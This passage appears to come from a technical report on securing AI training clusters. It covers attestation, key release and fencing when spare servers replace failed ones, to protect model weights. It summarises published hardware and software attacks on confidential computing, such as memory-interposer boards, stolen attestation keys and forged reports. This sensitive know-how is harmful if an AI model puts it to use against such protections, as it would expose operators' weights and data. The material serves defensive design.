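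Swapping one GPU report for another in transit means H no longer matches, and changing H invalidates the signature on the quote.

The hash alone proves only that the virtual machine had those reports. To establish that the GPUs are attached, the boot measurements must also show that the machine runs approved code, and that code must accept a report only from a GPU with which its driver has an encrypted session. The check therefore depends on Secure Boot and the driver. A hostile host might still relay the whole session to a distant GPU. The data would then go to a genuine GPU in confidential mode, but in a place the operator doesn't control, and only a check of the device's identity would reveal this.

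Nesting also fails if someone has stolen the processor's attestation key, since the thief can sign a quote with any hash.

In *PRA-TLS* (2026), the component that produces the evidence encrypts the nonce with a key that only protected software on the same machine can derive. If the software that received the request can decrypt the nonce, it is on the same machine as that component. This detects a relay between two processors, but it wouldn't show which GPU is attached, because a GPU can't derive the processor's key.

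Training servers pose a further problem because their GPUs exchange data directly with each other. Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink, so a training run can't adopt their draft unchanged. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode encrypts NVLink traffic on multi-GPU systems, but each GPU still has to identify the device at the other end. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, using keys rooted in the hardware and without relying on the host. They also say that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's protected environment for memory isolation and code verification.

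Until GPUs can do this for themselves, the verifier can look for inconsistencies. NVIDIA's results have an optional field that identifies each GPU's connections to the NVLink switches. Comparing this field with evidence from the switches should help expose a GPU that isn't wired into the server. This is harder in larger systems. In a talk on attesting whole racks, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components together as an open challenge.

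### Issuing the credential

If every check passes, the operator's certificate authority signs a short-lived certificate for K. The quote covers K, which establishes that approved software generated the matching private key inside the virtual machine that the verifier has just checked. From then on, the spare can identify itself with that private key, without repeating the whole exchange.

The certificate proves that the holder of the key passed at a particular time. It does not show what has happened to the machine since, so it needs an expiry date; the sample result from Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours. The certificate also does not entitle the spare to the weights. The key broker should decide separately whether to release them. If the virtual machine shuts down, it loses the private key and has to enrol again.

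### Named devices or approved types

An operator can approve a list of individual devices or every device of a given type. Approving a type is easier when a spare arrives in the middle of a run, because the new server can boot the approved image, pass the checks and join the pool without anyone updating the list.

TEE.fail makes it risky to approve machines by type, because an attacker can buy one suitable server, extract its key at leisure and use the key to forge evidence. If the policy names each device, that key should be useless, because its certificate chain leads back to a processor that isn't on the list. The attacker would have to steal a key from one of the run's own machines. The manufacturer's certificate shows only that a machine is genuine, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation add its own endorsement as a defence against physical attacks.

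A named list needn't slow recovery if staff add each spare when it arrives. The supplier can send the machines' identities before delivery, and staff can compare them with the hardware during inspection. Enrollment then delays recovery only if the spares run out and the operator needs a machine that nobody has enrolled.

Anyone who can edit the list can admit a machine, which makes the list a target. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations but let each organisation decide which operations count as sensitive. Adding a device to the list should count. With that safeguard, a named list is clearly the better choice for processors and GPUs. The operator should still check the type and firmware, because a listed device can be out of date.

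The SL5 draft doesn't settle the choice. The general US government control it builds on lets organisations define devices individually, by type, or both. The draft also has no rules for spare or replacement machines, only a remark, taken from the same government text, about finding several suppliers for replacement components. Its requirements to inspect new hardware before first use and test it before acceptance would presumably cover new spares. The draft may lack specific rules for spares because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, but it also gives operators no guidance on admitting a machine in the middle of a run.

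### Common failures

Machines that haven't been tampered with sometimes fail attestation too. Google Cloud warns that GPU attestation may report a mismatch in measurement record 9, and says that it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. The operator has to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside it doesn't help. This is a minor delay during enrolment, but during a swap the whole run would have to wait for another boot.

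The verification services can also fail. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel recommends building in retries, and also offers a local verifier that avoids sending each GPU report to NVIDIA but still needs NVIDIA's approved measurements and revocation data. Customers who don't supply an NVIDIA access key may also have their requests throttled.

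Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request. That is enough for an eight-GPU server, but a 72-GPU rack would need nine requests, and the operator would have to bind the results together. One of Intel's collection tools also returns an error if any GPU in the system is an unsupported type.

Enrolment software should record why a check failed. After a timeout, it can try again with a new nonce. If a measurement still doesn't match after a full restart, the machine should stay out of the pool until someone finds the cause.

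## How long a spare's check stays valid

A spare may wait hours or days between passing its checks and joining the run. In that time its firmware may change, NVIDIA may revoke a certificate, or somebody may open the case. If the Llama 3 run had kept 12 spares and replaced about six servers a day, each spare would have waited two days on average. The sample attestation result from Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours, so it would have expired long before the average spare joined the run.

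The operator therefore has to decide how old a check may be when the spare joins. The IETF's *RFC 9334* (Birkholz et al.), which defines the attester, verifier and relying party, explains that a machine can always change just after it produces its evidence. A policy can only shorten the time between producing the evidence and joining the run to a length the operator will accept.

### What can change while a spare waits

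| Change | Would new evidence reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The machine reboots | Yes, if it boots different software. If it boots the same image, the measurements look the same, but the spare has lost its private key |
| Someone updates the firmware | Yes, because the versions and measurements change |
| A manufacturer revokes a certificate or withdraws a firmware version | The measurements stay the same, but a verifier with current lists will reject them |
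| An attacker takes over software that is already running | Usually not |
| Someone tampers with the hardware | Usually not |

When revocation lists change, the verifier can check the stored evidence for all spares together, without asking the machines for new reports. Owners can also keep their own revocation list, so they can exclude a suspect machine without waiting for the manufacturer. In tests of *TEE Anchor*, checking such a list took less than a millisecond, so delay is no reason to skip the check when a spare is swapped in.

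A compromise of running software is much harder to detect. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a piece of evidence may be far older than its signature. The processor measures the kernel at boot, so a quote signed at midnight contains the same kernel measurement as one signed at noon, even if the kernel was compromised in between.

Intel's design does somewhat better than AMD's here. According to *Proof of Cloud*, AMD's measurement covers only the launch of the virtual machine, while Intel provides registers that can record software loaded later. *EnclaveX* uses a kernel module to measure the AI program itself, which adds about 15 milliseconds to each attestation. Such measurements would reveal a substituted training program, but probably not an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved program after it starts.

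Rebooting a spare would remove an attacker's code that exists only in memory, provided the disk image is read-only. An operator could reboot idle spares in turn, perhaps once a day, and repeat the boot and evidence checks each time. The run loses no training time as long as enough other spares are ready.

### How to prove that evidence is recent

Birkholz and colleagues describe three methods of showing that evidence is recent: nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers. A nonce is a number that the verifier sends and the machine includes in its signed evidence, which shows that the machine signed after the verifier sent it. The machine doesn't need a clock, but the verifier has to remember each nonce and time the answer by its own clock. The machine and the verifier must exchange messages for every check, so this method fails if the verifier is unreachable.

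With timestamps, the machine signs the current time along with its measurements, and the verifier doesn't have to send a request first. Both sides then need trusted, synchronised clocks, but many protected environments have no clock except the host's. At noon, a hostile host could set that clock forward to midnight, collect signed evidence, tamper with the machine, and then present the evidence at midnight as new. Timestamps work better on the verifier's result than on the machine's evidence, because the operator can run both the verifier and the key broker and keep their clocks synchronised.

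A central service sends a new value, called an epoch identifier, to all the machines and verifiers at regular intervals. Each machine includes the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier accepts only recent ones. Only the central service needs a clock. The verifier keeps a short list of identifiers instead of one nonce per machine, which could help when thousands of members of a run must be checked at once. An attacker who delays new identifiers on their way to the verifier can make old evidence look current, even if the messages are protected against alteration and reordering.

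Nonces are easy to track for a dozen spares, so they are the obvious choice for evidence. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft about certificate requests, leaves open whether the verifier or the relying party creates the nonce. At a swap, the relying party is the key broker. It makes sense for the broker to create the nonce and confirm that it appears in the result, because the broker can then measure the whole delay between sending the nonce and releasing the key. If that delay exceeds a set limit, the broker should start again.

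### Stored results, schedules and fresh challenges

The simplest policy is to accept a stored result up to a maximum age. This adds almost nothing to recovery time and works when the verifier is down. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for running AI agents on confidential hardware, in which a user attests the platform once, agrees an encryption key with it, and then sends later requests without attesting it again. A training run with this policy would have to accept results that were often two days old, or else keep renewing them.

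A second policy is to repeat the check on a schedule. In the rental network that Patidar and colleagues described in July 2026, every machine attests again about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time. If a machine fails, the platform immediately marks it offline and moves its work elsewhere. The platform calculates payments to hardware owners at the same interval, so the interval probably depends more on the payment system than on how quickly a machine could go bad.

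For 12 spares, the same schedule would mean 240 checks a day, all on idle machines. If a machine failed at a random moment, a spare's most recent check would be 36 minutes old on average. Checking more often would be easy with a pool this small, but it would put more load on the manufacturers' services.

The policy should also list events that trigger an immediate check, including a GPU reset, a firmware update, an unexplained restart, a lost network connection, a change to the approved measurements and any visit to the machine. A hostile host could hide some of these events, so the operator should, where possible, detect them from outside the machine, for instance through the network switches, the manufacturers' revocation services and the building's door records.

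The strictest policy is to send a new nonce when the run needs the spare, and to release keys only after the spare has passed the check. This reduces the time between check and use to seconds, but the run may have to wait for the check to finish.

### What a check at the swap costs

Two published measurements indicate how long attestation takes. *EnclaveX* reports a mean of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, with little variation, for an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H200 GPU. This covers the time from the start of attestation until the machine receives the result. Conditions were favourable, because the verifier ran on the same host and Intel's certificates were already in a local cache. The researchers also skipped verifying the processor's signatures, because Intel's library couldn't do this for their pre-production model, and skipped any GPU measurements their verifier didn't recognise.

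Bodea and colleagues found that attesting their platform took an average of 8.3 seconds over 100 runs. They used an AMD server with one NVIDIA H100 and contacted the attestation service over HTTPS. Attesting the language model took another 15.6 seconds, but a spare has no model to attest before it joins. The 1.16-second test used a different processor, GPU and verification software, so the difference between 1.16 and 8.3 seconds doesn't show how much time a remote verifier adds.

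Dividing each time by the interval between failures gives the share of training time lost if the whole run waits for the check after every failure:

| Attestation time | One failure per 11,135 s | One failure per 828 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 s (*EnclaveX*) | 0.010%, or 9 seconds a day | 0.14%, or 2 minutes a day |
| 8.3 s (Bodea and colleagues) | 0.075%, or 64 seconds a day | 1.0%, or 14 minutes a day |

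At the Llama 3 failure rate, even the slower check would have taken less than an hour in total over the 54 days. At the higher rate, that check would take up a third of the 25 seconds that a run can lose per failure and still reach an ETTR of 0.97.

The actual delay could be shorter, because the spare can answer the challenge while the run is doing something else. In the restart breakdown from Lao and colleagues, stopping the job and cleaning up took 31 seconds, so a check that started at the same time would have finished before the cleanup did. A faster swap leaves less time for this overlap.

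It could also be higher, because neither measurement covers an eight-GPU server or a 72-GPU rack. If the slower time grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, an eight-GPU server would take 66 seconds, and the run would lose 0.6% of its time at the lower failure rate and 8% at the higher one. This estimate is probably too high, since the processor needs only one quote and the GPUs could prepare their reports at the same time. Nobody seems to have published the measurement, so an operator should make it before settling on a policy.

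### Whether to challenge every spare at the swap

A fresh challenge may not add much to a 72-minute schedule. A spare that can still use its private key hasn't rebooted since it enrolled, and the verifier can apply new revocation lists without contacting the machine. A fresh challenge could still catch changes such as a GPU reset or newly loaded software, but an honest machine is unlikely to undergo one unnoticed in the half hour before a swap.

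However, an attacker who controls several hosts could wait for a spare to pass its scheduled check, tamper with it, and then crash a member so that the spare replaces it. A fixed schedule gives the attacker up to 72 minutes to do this. Random intervals would make the timing harder, but a challenge at the swap would force the attacker to tamper in a way that the evidence doesn't reveal. The challenge seems worth an overhead of about 1% or less, so the policy should require it at every swap unless tests on the run's own servers show a much longer delay.

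The challenge has to cover the device's identity as well as its software. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a supposedly attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Matching the processor's identity against the operator's own certificate should make it much harder. This check added only about 5 milliseconds in the *TEE Anchor* tests.

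The scheduled checks are still useful, because they find problems such as Google Cloud's GPU measurement mismatch while there is time to fix them.

A run that relies on a fresh challenge can't admit a spare unless a verifier responds. In the rental network, the evidence passes from the machine to a validator, then to the key broker, then to Intel, and a break anywhere in that chain stops the check. A network fault that disables a member could also cut the spares off from the verifier, so the verifier should have a separate network path to them.

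The *EnclaveX* test shows that much of the verification can happen locally. An operator could run several verifiers on trusted machines in the same building, with local copies of the manufacturers' certificates and revocation lists. The host being checked should not normally control the verifier. The local copies also go out of date, so the policy needs to set a maximum age for them. If every verifier is down, the spare stays out of the run and the operator has to manage the shortage.

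### Tampering that new evidence doesn't reveal

Physical tampering can defeat a check made only seconds before the swap. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham demonstrated Battering RAM, a $50 circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory. They described the board as "behaving transparently during startup and passing all trust checks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Later, the attacker flips a switch and the board starts redirecting memory accesses. KU Leuven notes that an attacker could get the necessary access through maintenance staff and leave no trace.

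Battering RAM worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The newer attack, DDRop, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board, built from $159 of parts, that an attacker can install in minutes. The board drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The attacker also needs control of the host's software.

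The researchers used this board to switch an Intel confidential virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory unencrypted and then restore the original state. The virtual machine's attestation status was the same afterwards. A repeated check would presumably catch this only if it ran while debug mode was on. An attacker could fit the board to a waiting spare and copy the spare's memory after it had joined the run and received its keys.

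That attack works only in the default memory protection mode of Intel's system, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found another that also works in the stronger mode. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrites its launch measurement with the value for an approved machine. Intel's security module then issues a valid report containing the false measurement. A new nonce doesn't prevent this, because the report is new. A list of named devices doesn't prevent it either if the attacked server is one of the run's own.

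A stolen attestation key causes the same problem. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's service rated fully up to date. A thief can use such a key to answer every new nonce until the operator or the manufacturer revokes the key. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying memory encryption with a processor update.

Guarding the building doesn't prevent every theft of this kind, because some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another software-only attack on AMD's system, in which a malicious host can forge valid attestation reports without stealing a key.

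An unexplained absence may alert the operator to a physical attack on a spare. Fitting a board between the processor and its memory requires removing a memory module, which normally means switching the server off. If a spare goes offline for ten minutes without explanation, somebody should inspect it before it returns to the pool, even if its attestation evidence is perfect. A board installed before the server arrived would cause no such absence, so the inspection at enrolment has to find it.

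## Which keys a spare may hold before it joins

Even a fresh check can miss a doctored spare, so the operator should limit what an idle spare could reveal. A spare with no secrets in its memory gives a thief nothing to steal, but it has more to do when a machine fails. Some secrets are much more dangerous to hand out early than others:

| Secret | What a thief could do with it | Does an idle spare need it? |
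|---|---|---|
| Machine identity keys | Pose as that one machine | Yes |
| Disk or image key | Read that machine's disk | Only if the disk is encrypted |
| Training code | Copy the model's design and training methods | Only to warm up in advance |
| Data keys | Read the training data | No |
| Checkpoint keys | Copy the weights | No |
| Network keys | Read or alter traffic between members, including gradients | No |

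A spare can't attest without its identity keys. The GPU's signing key stays inside the chip, but the private key that the virtual machine generated at enrolment is in memory, where an attack like DDRop could copy it. An attacker who copied it could pose as the spare until the spare's certificate expired, but only if they could also answer a fresh attestation challenge.

The disk key is often unnecessary. *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024) describes two ways to boot a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. In the first, the disk contains no secrets. The kernel checks each block it reads against a tree of hashes, and the boot measurements cover the tree's root, so any change to the disk is detectable. The machine boots without waiting for a key and receives its secrets later. In the second, the owner encrypts the disk, as in the rental network of Patidar and colleagues, and the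 machine must wait for the key to boot.

An unencrypted disk is better for a spare than an encrypted one, because the spare can reboot even when the key broker is down. But the host can read everything on an unencrypted disk, so the training code has to arrive separately in encrypted form. If an operator does encrypt the disks, each machine should have its own key, so that a stolen key opens only one disk.

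A replacement needs data keys once it joins, but perhaps not all of them. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's system, a failed group resumes from the point in the data where it stopped, so it trains on each batch exactly once. If the operator encrypts each block of data with its own key, the replacement needs only the keys for the remaining blocks.

A fast swap requires the spare to contact the members before it joins, so the network keys need some care. In the system built by Lao and colleagues, members and a newcomer can exchange addresses and details of the network layout while training continues. An attested run can allow this exchange if the spare receives a separate key for setup messages but not the keys that protect gradients and weights.

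### Three ways to deliver the keys

The simplest design is to give the spare everything in advance:

1. The spare passes its enrolment checks.
2. The key broker sends it the code, data, checkpoint and network keys.
3. The spare decrypts the latest checkpoint and waits.
4. When a member fails, the spare takes its place without contacting the broker.

A more cautious design delivers the checkpoint key in advance, but locked. Call the checkpoint key C, the unlocking key W, and the spare's enrolled public key K:

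1. A key service encrypts C with W, then encrypts the result again with K, and sends this package to the spare.
2. The broker keeps W.
3. When a member fails, the spare attests again and the broker checks the release conditions.
4. The broker encrypts W with K and sends it.
5. The spare removes the outer layer of the package with its private key and the inner layer with W, and can then decrypt the checkpoint.

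The spare can't open the package while it waits, and neither can the broker. The data and network keys can travel in similar packages.

The strictest design releases everything at the swap:

1. The spare waits with only its identity keys and the approved image.
2. When a member fails, the spare attests again and the broker checks the release conditions.
3. The broker obtains the code, data, checkpoint and network keys and sends them, encrypted with K.
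4. The spare decrypts the code, warms up, loads the checkpoint and joins.

The locked design is easy to get wrong. Keys sent to a spare in advance need a second layer of encryption, and the key to that layer must be kept elsewhere until the spare joins. Intel's *key broker service* checks the attestation result against the policy for the requested key, then encrypts the key so that only the holder of the requester's private key can decrypt it. This protects the key in transit, but a spare that receives it in advance can decrypt it immediately, so the operator has in effect given the spare everything early.

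| | Everything in advance | Locked key in advance | Everything at the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay at the swap | None for keys | One attestation and one short message | The same, plus decrypting the code and warming up |
| What a compromised idle spare exposes | Weights, data, code and traffic | The code, if the spare has warmed up | Only its own identity |
| Services needed at the swap | None to obtain keys | Verifier and broker | Verifier, broker and the store that holds the keys |

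Most of the difference in delay comes from warming up, which averaged 108 seconds in the restart breakdown for 8,192 GPUs. The encryption adds very little, since a key is a few dozen bytes and sending C at the swap takes about as long as sending W. If the whole run waits 108 seconds after every failure, it loses 1% of its time at the Llama 3 failure interval and 13% at the projected interval of 828 seconds. An operator can avoid most of that loss by releasing the code early, and can still release everything else late.

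The locked package allows the store holding the checkpoint keys to be offline during the swap. The broker also never has access to those keys, so a thief would have to compromise both the broker and the spare to get them.

The spare can fetch the encrypted checkpoint early under any of these designs. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes this for AI services, where a machine may download the encrypted model before it has the key. But a training spare doesn't know which member it will replace, so it would have to store every part of the checkpoint. The spare may not need a stored checkpoint if another member has a copy of the failed machine's state. In Lao and colleagues' design, that member sends the copy directly from its memory. The network key then protects the weights, so the broker should release that key under the same conditions as a checkpoint key.

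Late release helps less when spares join quickly. In the Llama 3 example, each spare waits only about two days, so an attacker who has tampered with one could wait for it to join and receive its keys. In a smaller job with 128 machines, one machine would fail about every six and a half days at ByteDance's failure rate, so each of the job's two spares would wait about 13 days. Late release is still worthwhile in the Llama 3 job, because a spare that receives its keys on joining can be given far fewer than one that has to be ready for any role.

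### A worked example with two spares

Suppose the 128-machine job trains 16 copies of the model, and each copy is spread over eight machines. Each machine holds one eighth of the layers, which engineers call a pipeline stage. The operator can encrypt the whole checkpoint with one key, or split it into eight shards, one per stage, each with its own key. This table counts the machines that can decrypt the checkpoint while the two spares are idle:

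| Design | One key: machines that can read everything | Eight keys: machines that can read a given shard | Eight keys: machines that can read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in advance | 130 | 18 | 2 |
| Locked key in advance | 128 | 16 | 0 |
| Everything at the swap | 128 | 16 | 0 |

With eight keys, a thief who breaks into one member gets an eighth of the model and would need to break into a member from each of the eight stages to get all of it. Giving the spares their keys in advance removes this protection, because a spare that must be ready for any role needs all eight. The two idle machines then become the only ones in the cluster that can read the whole checkpoint. With late release, a spare that replaces a stage 3 machine gets only the stage 3 key.

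The failed machine may still hold its key after a swap, in which case 17 machines hold the key for that shard. Changing the keys afterwards protects only later checkpoints, so an old key still opens any old copy a thief has saved. Using a new key for each checkpoint limits the loss to checkpoints the machine could already read.

Existing software can keep the keys separate. NVIDIA's *Attestation* page describes Trustee, an open-source key broker that identifies most secrets by a three-part path. An operator could use the parts for the run, the checkpoint number and the stage, and write a policy for each path. The default policy refuses clients that haven't presented valid evidence from protected hardware, but this isn't enough because an idle spare can present such evidence.

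Splitting the keys works less well when members exchange weights during training. In some layouts, each member stores a slice of every layer and collects the other slices from its neighbours at each step. A compromised member can then copy the whole model as it passes through, regardless of which checkpoint keys it holds. Separate keys would still limit what a thief could decrypt from storage.

### When the broker may release a key

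*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, sets three conditions for releasing a secret. The virtual machine must have an approved launch measurement and recent enough firmware, its software must match a signed list, and the secret's own policy must allow release to that combination of machine measurement and software.

These conditions ensure that an approved program receives the key, but they don't distinguish between machines. C8s deliberately ties release to what a machine is running and not to which machine it is. A member and an idle spare in a training run can have identical measurements and software, so the spare would qualify for the key all day. The broker therefore also needs proof that this spare is replacing a particular member now. It should release the key for a shard only if it has all of these:

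- **A valid attestation result.** The verifier has signed it, and it contains the nonce that the broker sent for this swap. The processor and every GPU meet the current policy, their identities are on the list of enrolled devices, and the result includes the spare's public key K.
- **A current credential.** The certificate that the operator issued for K at enrolment has neither expired nor been revoked, and the spare signs its request with the matching private key.
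- **A signed replacement order.** It names the run, the spare's key K, the failed member, the stage and the checkpoint. It also has a serial number and expires within minutes.

The same K must appear in all three, or an attacker could combine one machine's attestation result with another machine's replacement order. The broker should record the serial number so that nobody can use an order twice, and it should encrypt the released key with K. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* similarly requires that the public key used to encrypt the export appear in the attestation claims and that the attested environment own it.

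### Why the scheduler can't approve its own request

The scheduler assigns work to machines, so it will usually be the first to propose a replacement. Letting it sign the replacement order too would be convenient but risky, because a scheduler takes instructions from many users and programs, which makes it easier to attack than a small service with one job. Asad and colleagues treat the whole control plane, including the scheduler, as untrusted, partly because customers of managed cloud services can't attest it. They note that a compromised control plane could start a malicious program next to the real one and have it read decrypted secrets from shared memory. In C8s, software on each machine prevents this by refusing to run any program that isn't on the signed list.

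In the worked example, a compromised scheduler that can sign orders could declare eight healthy members dead, one from each stage, and name the same spare as the replacement each time. The spare would pass attestation and collect all eight shard keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* states the general principle that the provider doesn't release the key "because a pod asked for it" (a pod is a unit of work that the scheduler places on a machine).

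A separate membership service should therefore sign the order. It would run on its own attested machines, keep the list of current members, and confirm with the other members that the failed one had stopped responding. It would give each K only one role, so a spare that had received one shard key would have to restart and enrol again before receiving another.

Having a person approve every swap would slow recovery, but an engineer could approve only the unusual ones. In the 128-machine job, independent failures should require three or more replacements on fewer than one day in a thousand, so the membership service could sign the first two replacement orders of the day automatically and require an engineer's approval for the third. The scheduler could still disrupt the run by not proposing replacements, but it couldn't obtain the weights that way.

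### Relying on the broker

Releasing keys late means no spare can join while the broker is down. In C8s, when the service that issues certificates and releases keys is down, existing members keep running until their certificates expire, but no new machine can join. Asad and colleagues run two copies of this service at once. Each new copy has to attest to an existing one before it receives the service's signing key. If every copy fails at once, that key is lost, and the operator has to verify a new service by hand. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves redundancy for the Trustee broker and any external key store to the operator.

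Running more copies of the key broker makes an outage less likely, but each copy that holds the keys gives an attacker another place to steal them from. *C8s* recommends keeping the keys in a separate deposit service, which checks the attestation evidence itself and encrypts the key for the requesting machine. A compromised broker then exposes only encrypted keys, but both the broker and the deposit service must be working when the spare is swapped in.

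*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable AI inference, instead splits a private key into shares held on several servers. Each server sends its share only to a machine that has attested, and the machine needs a set number of shares to reconstruct the key. With five servers and a threshold of three, a run could lose two servers and still admit spares, and a thief who broke into two would learn nothing useful. The spare needs three responses instead of one, but it can request them all at once, so this looks like a good arrangement for the unlocking keys.

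### What warming up reveals

The fastest published warm-up uses model state and real training results as well as code, so it would not work if only the code were released early. Lao and colleagues have a standby run the real training code in isolation. At the start of the job, a few designated machines save the outputs of their communication with other machines during the first iteration, or the first few. The standby later loads an initial state from a checkpoint and runs an iteration. Whenever the code would receive data from another machine, the software supplies the saved output instead. With pipeline stages, the standby does this up to three times, once each as a first, middle and last stage.

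The saved outputs can include activations, the numbers that one stage passes to the next. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different input texts produce different activations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from them. The proof covers untrained models as well as trained ones, so even recordings from the first iteration could reveal the input text.

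*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the algorithm needs the model's weights and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. A warmed standby could have what the algorithm needs, because it loads the first stage's layers for one warm-up and, if the middle-stage recording comes from the second stage, also has the activations those layers produced. Adding noise to the recordings isn't a reliable defence. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested noise-based protection and still recovered text close in meaning to the original, even when the noise seriously damaged the model's output.

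The recordings cover only a tiny part of the training data, so the loaded model state may matter more. The random weights at the start of a run contain nothing learned, but a spare that warms up from a recent checkpoint handles trained layers before anyone has approved it as a replacement. In the worked example, those layers come from up to three of the eight stages.

The weights are the easier problem. When the standby joins, Lao and colleagues replace everything it loaded for its warm-up with the current state, so those values don't affect the training result. The standby could therefore warm up with freshly generated random weights of the right shape.

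The operator could replace the recordings with synthetic tensors, which are arrays of made-up numbers with the same shapes, number formats and typical sizes. Lao and colleagues warn that dummy values or zeros can easily produce invalid numbers or trigger the code's own error checks, and they don't report testing more realistic synthetic values. The nearest precedent is Meta's debugging tool, which Salpekar and colleagues used to imitate a very large run on ordinary processors. They found that an early version of one coordination step would take nine seconds at a scale of 100,000. But the tool often skips the calculations and passes along only the tensors' shapes, whereas warming up a GPU requires compiling and running the real calculations, so this work doesn't show that synthetic values would be enough. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

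Recording an iteration on public text seems safer. Before the secret training began, the operator would run the real code once with random weights and public documents, and save the outputs for the spares. Lao and colleagues tested something close to this, since their experiments used Wikitext, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. The operator should still check, on a trusted machine, that a spare warmed this way starts its first real iteration as fast as one warmed on real recordings.

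None of these substitutes hides the training code, because the spare has to compile and run it. An owner who considers the code too valuable to put on an idle machine can leave it out of the image, let the spare sleep like the standbys in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, and release the code at the swap. The run would then wait for the spare to warm up after every failure.

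## Shutting out the failed machine and changing the shared keys

Once a spare has its keys, two machines may be able to act in the same role. A run usually treats a machine as failed when the others stop receiving its messages, but a broken network connection looks the same as a crash. Suppose a faulty switch cuts off a stage 3 machine for two minutes and a spare takes its place. When the switch recovers, the old machine still has its certificate, its network keys and its part of the weights, and its software may try to resume where it stopped. It could send out-of-date gradients to its old neighbours or save an old checkpoint over a newer one.

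Machines often leave a run while they are still working. For example, when ByteDance's recovery system removes a group of eight machines from a hung job, most of them are usually healthy and leave with keys that still work. An attacker who controls a host could also disconnect a member, wait for the spare to join, and then use the old machine's keys.

The operator can't rely on telling the old machine to shut down, because the message may not arrive and a hostile host can ignore it. Removal, which engineers call fencing, has to work through the remaining members and the operator's own services, without the old machine's help.

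### Removing a member

The membership service, which signs replacement orders, starts by issuing a new membership list. The list gives each member's public key and role, and its number is one higher than the previous list's. For example, list 411 might assign a stage 3 role to the old machine, and list 412 might assign it to the spare. Because the role moves from one machine to the other in a single update, no valid list gives it to both.

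Each member keeps the highest-numbered list it has seen and refuses connections from any machine that isn't on it. The checkpoint store does the same, so the old machine can't overwrite a newer checkpoint. If the membership service split in two, each half could issue its own list 412. An operator can prevent this by running three copies of the service and requiring two of them to agree on every list.

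The rest of the removal can then proceed in parallel:

| Step | What it prevents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Every remaining member confirms list 412 | Two machines acting in one role | Before training resumes |
| The key broker and checkpoint store reject the old certificate | The old machine obtaining more keys or overwriting checkpoints | Before training resumes |
| Peers stop using and accepting the old network keys | The old machine reading new traffic or sending false gradients | Before training resumes |
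| The operator blocks the old machine's network ports | Floods of unwanted traffic | Within seconds, but training need not wait |
| Staff update other revocation lists and switch the machine off | Use of the machine elsewhere | Afterwards |

Every member has to confirm the list because a member that missed it might still accept the old machine. If a member doesn't answer within a set time, the service should remove that member too.

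On an InfiniBand network, which is common in AI clusters, the operator can block a machine by removing its ports from the run's partition, the group of ports that may communicate with each other. NVIDIA explains that only a network manager with the right management key can change a port's configuration, so a hostile host without that key shouldn't be able to undo the block. NVIDIA's network software can also control access by each device's hardware identifier. The operator still has to change the keys after blocking the ports, because someone who taps a cable elsewhere in the building could still decrypt traffic with a key copied from the old machine.

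### One key per pair or one for the whole group

Which keys have to change depends on which machines share them. With pairwise keys, each pair of machines that exchange data has its own key. The failed machine holds only the keys for its own connections, so the machines it was connected to delete those keys and set up new ones with the spare. All other keys stay the same.

If all 2,048 servers in a run the size of Llama 3 were connected to each other, they would have 2,096,128 pairwise keys, and one replacement would change 2,047 of them. Real runs usually need far fewer connections. In the earlier example of 128 machines, with 16 copies of the model in eight stages, a machine in a middle stage exchanges data with the stages before and after it. It also combines gradients with the 15 machines that hold the same stage in the other copies. If those 16 machines pass gradients around a ring,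 each has two neighbours, so a replacement changes only four keys in total. If they all connect directly, it changes 17.

The main drawback is that keeping a separate key for every active connection can strain a network device's memory. IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft extension to the IPsec family of network encryption protocols, warns of this problem and proposes calculating each key when needed from a master secret and details of the connection.

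With a group key, each machine stores one key however large the run is. But the old machine still has that key, so it can decrypt traffic between any two members and forge messages from any of them. All 2,047 remaining members need a new key, including those that never exchanged data with the old machine. The operator can't save time by handing out the next key in advance, because the machine that fails would have it too.

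### Sending a new group key to 2,048 machines

In the simplest method, the membership service encrypts the new key separately for each of the 2,047 remaining members and the spare. At 200 bytes a message, the 2,048 messages come to about 0.4 megabytes. If each encryption takes a tenth of a millisecond, one processor core needs about 0.2 seconds.

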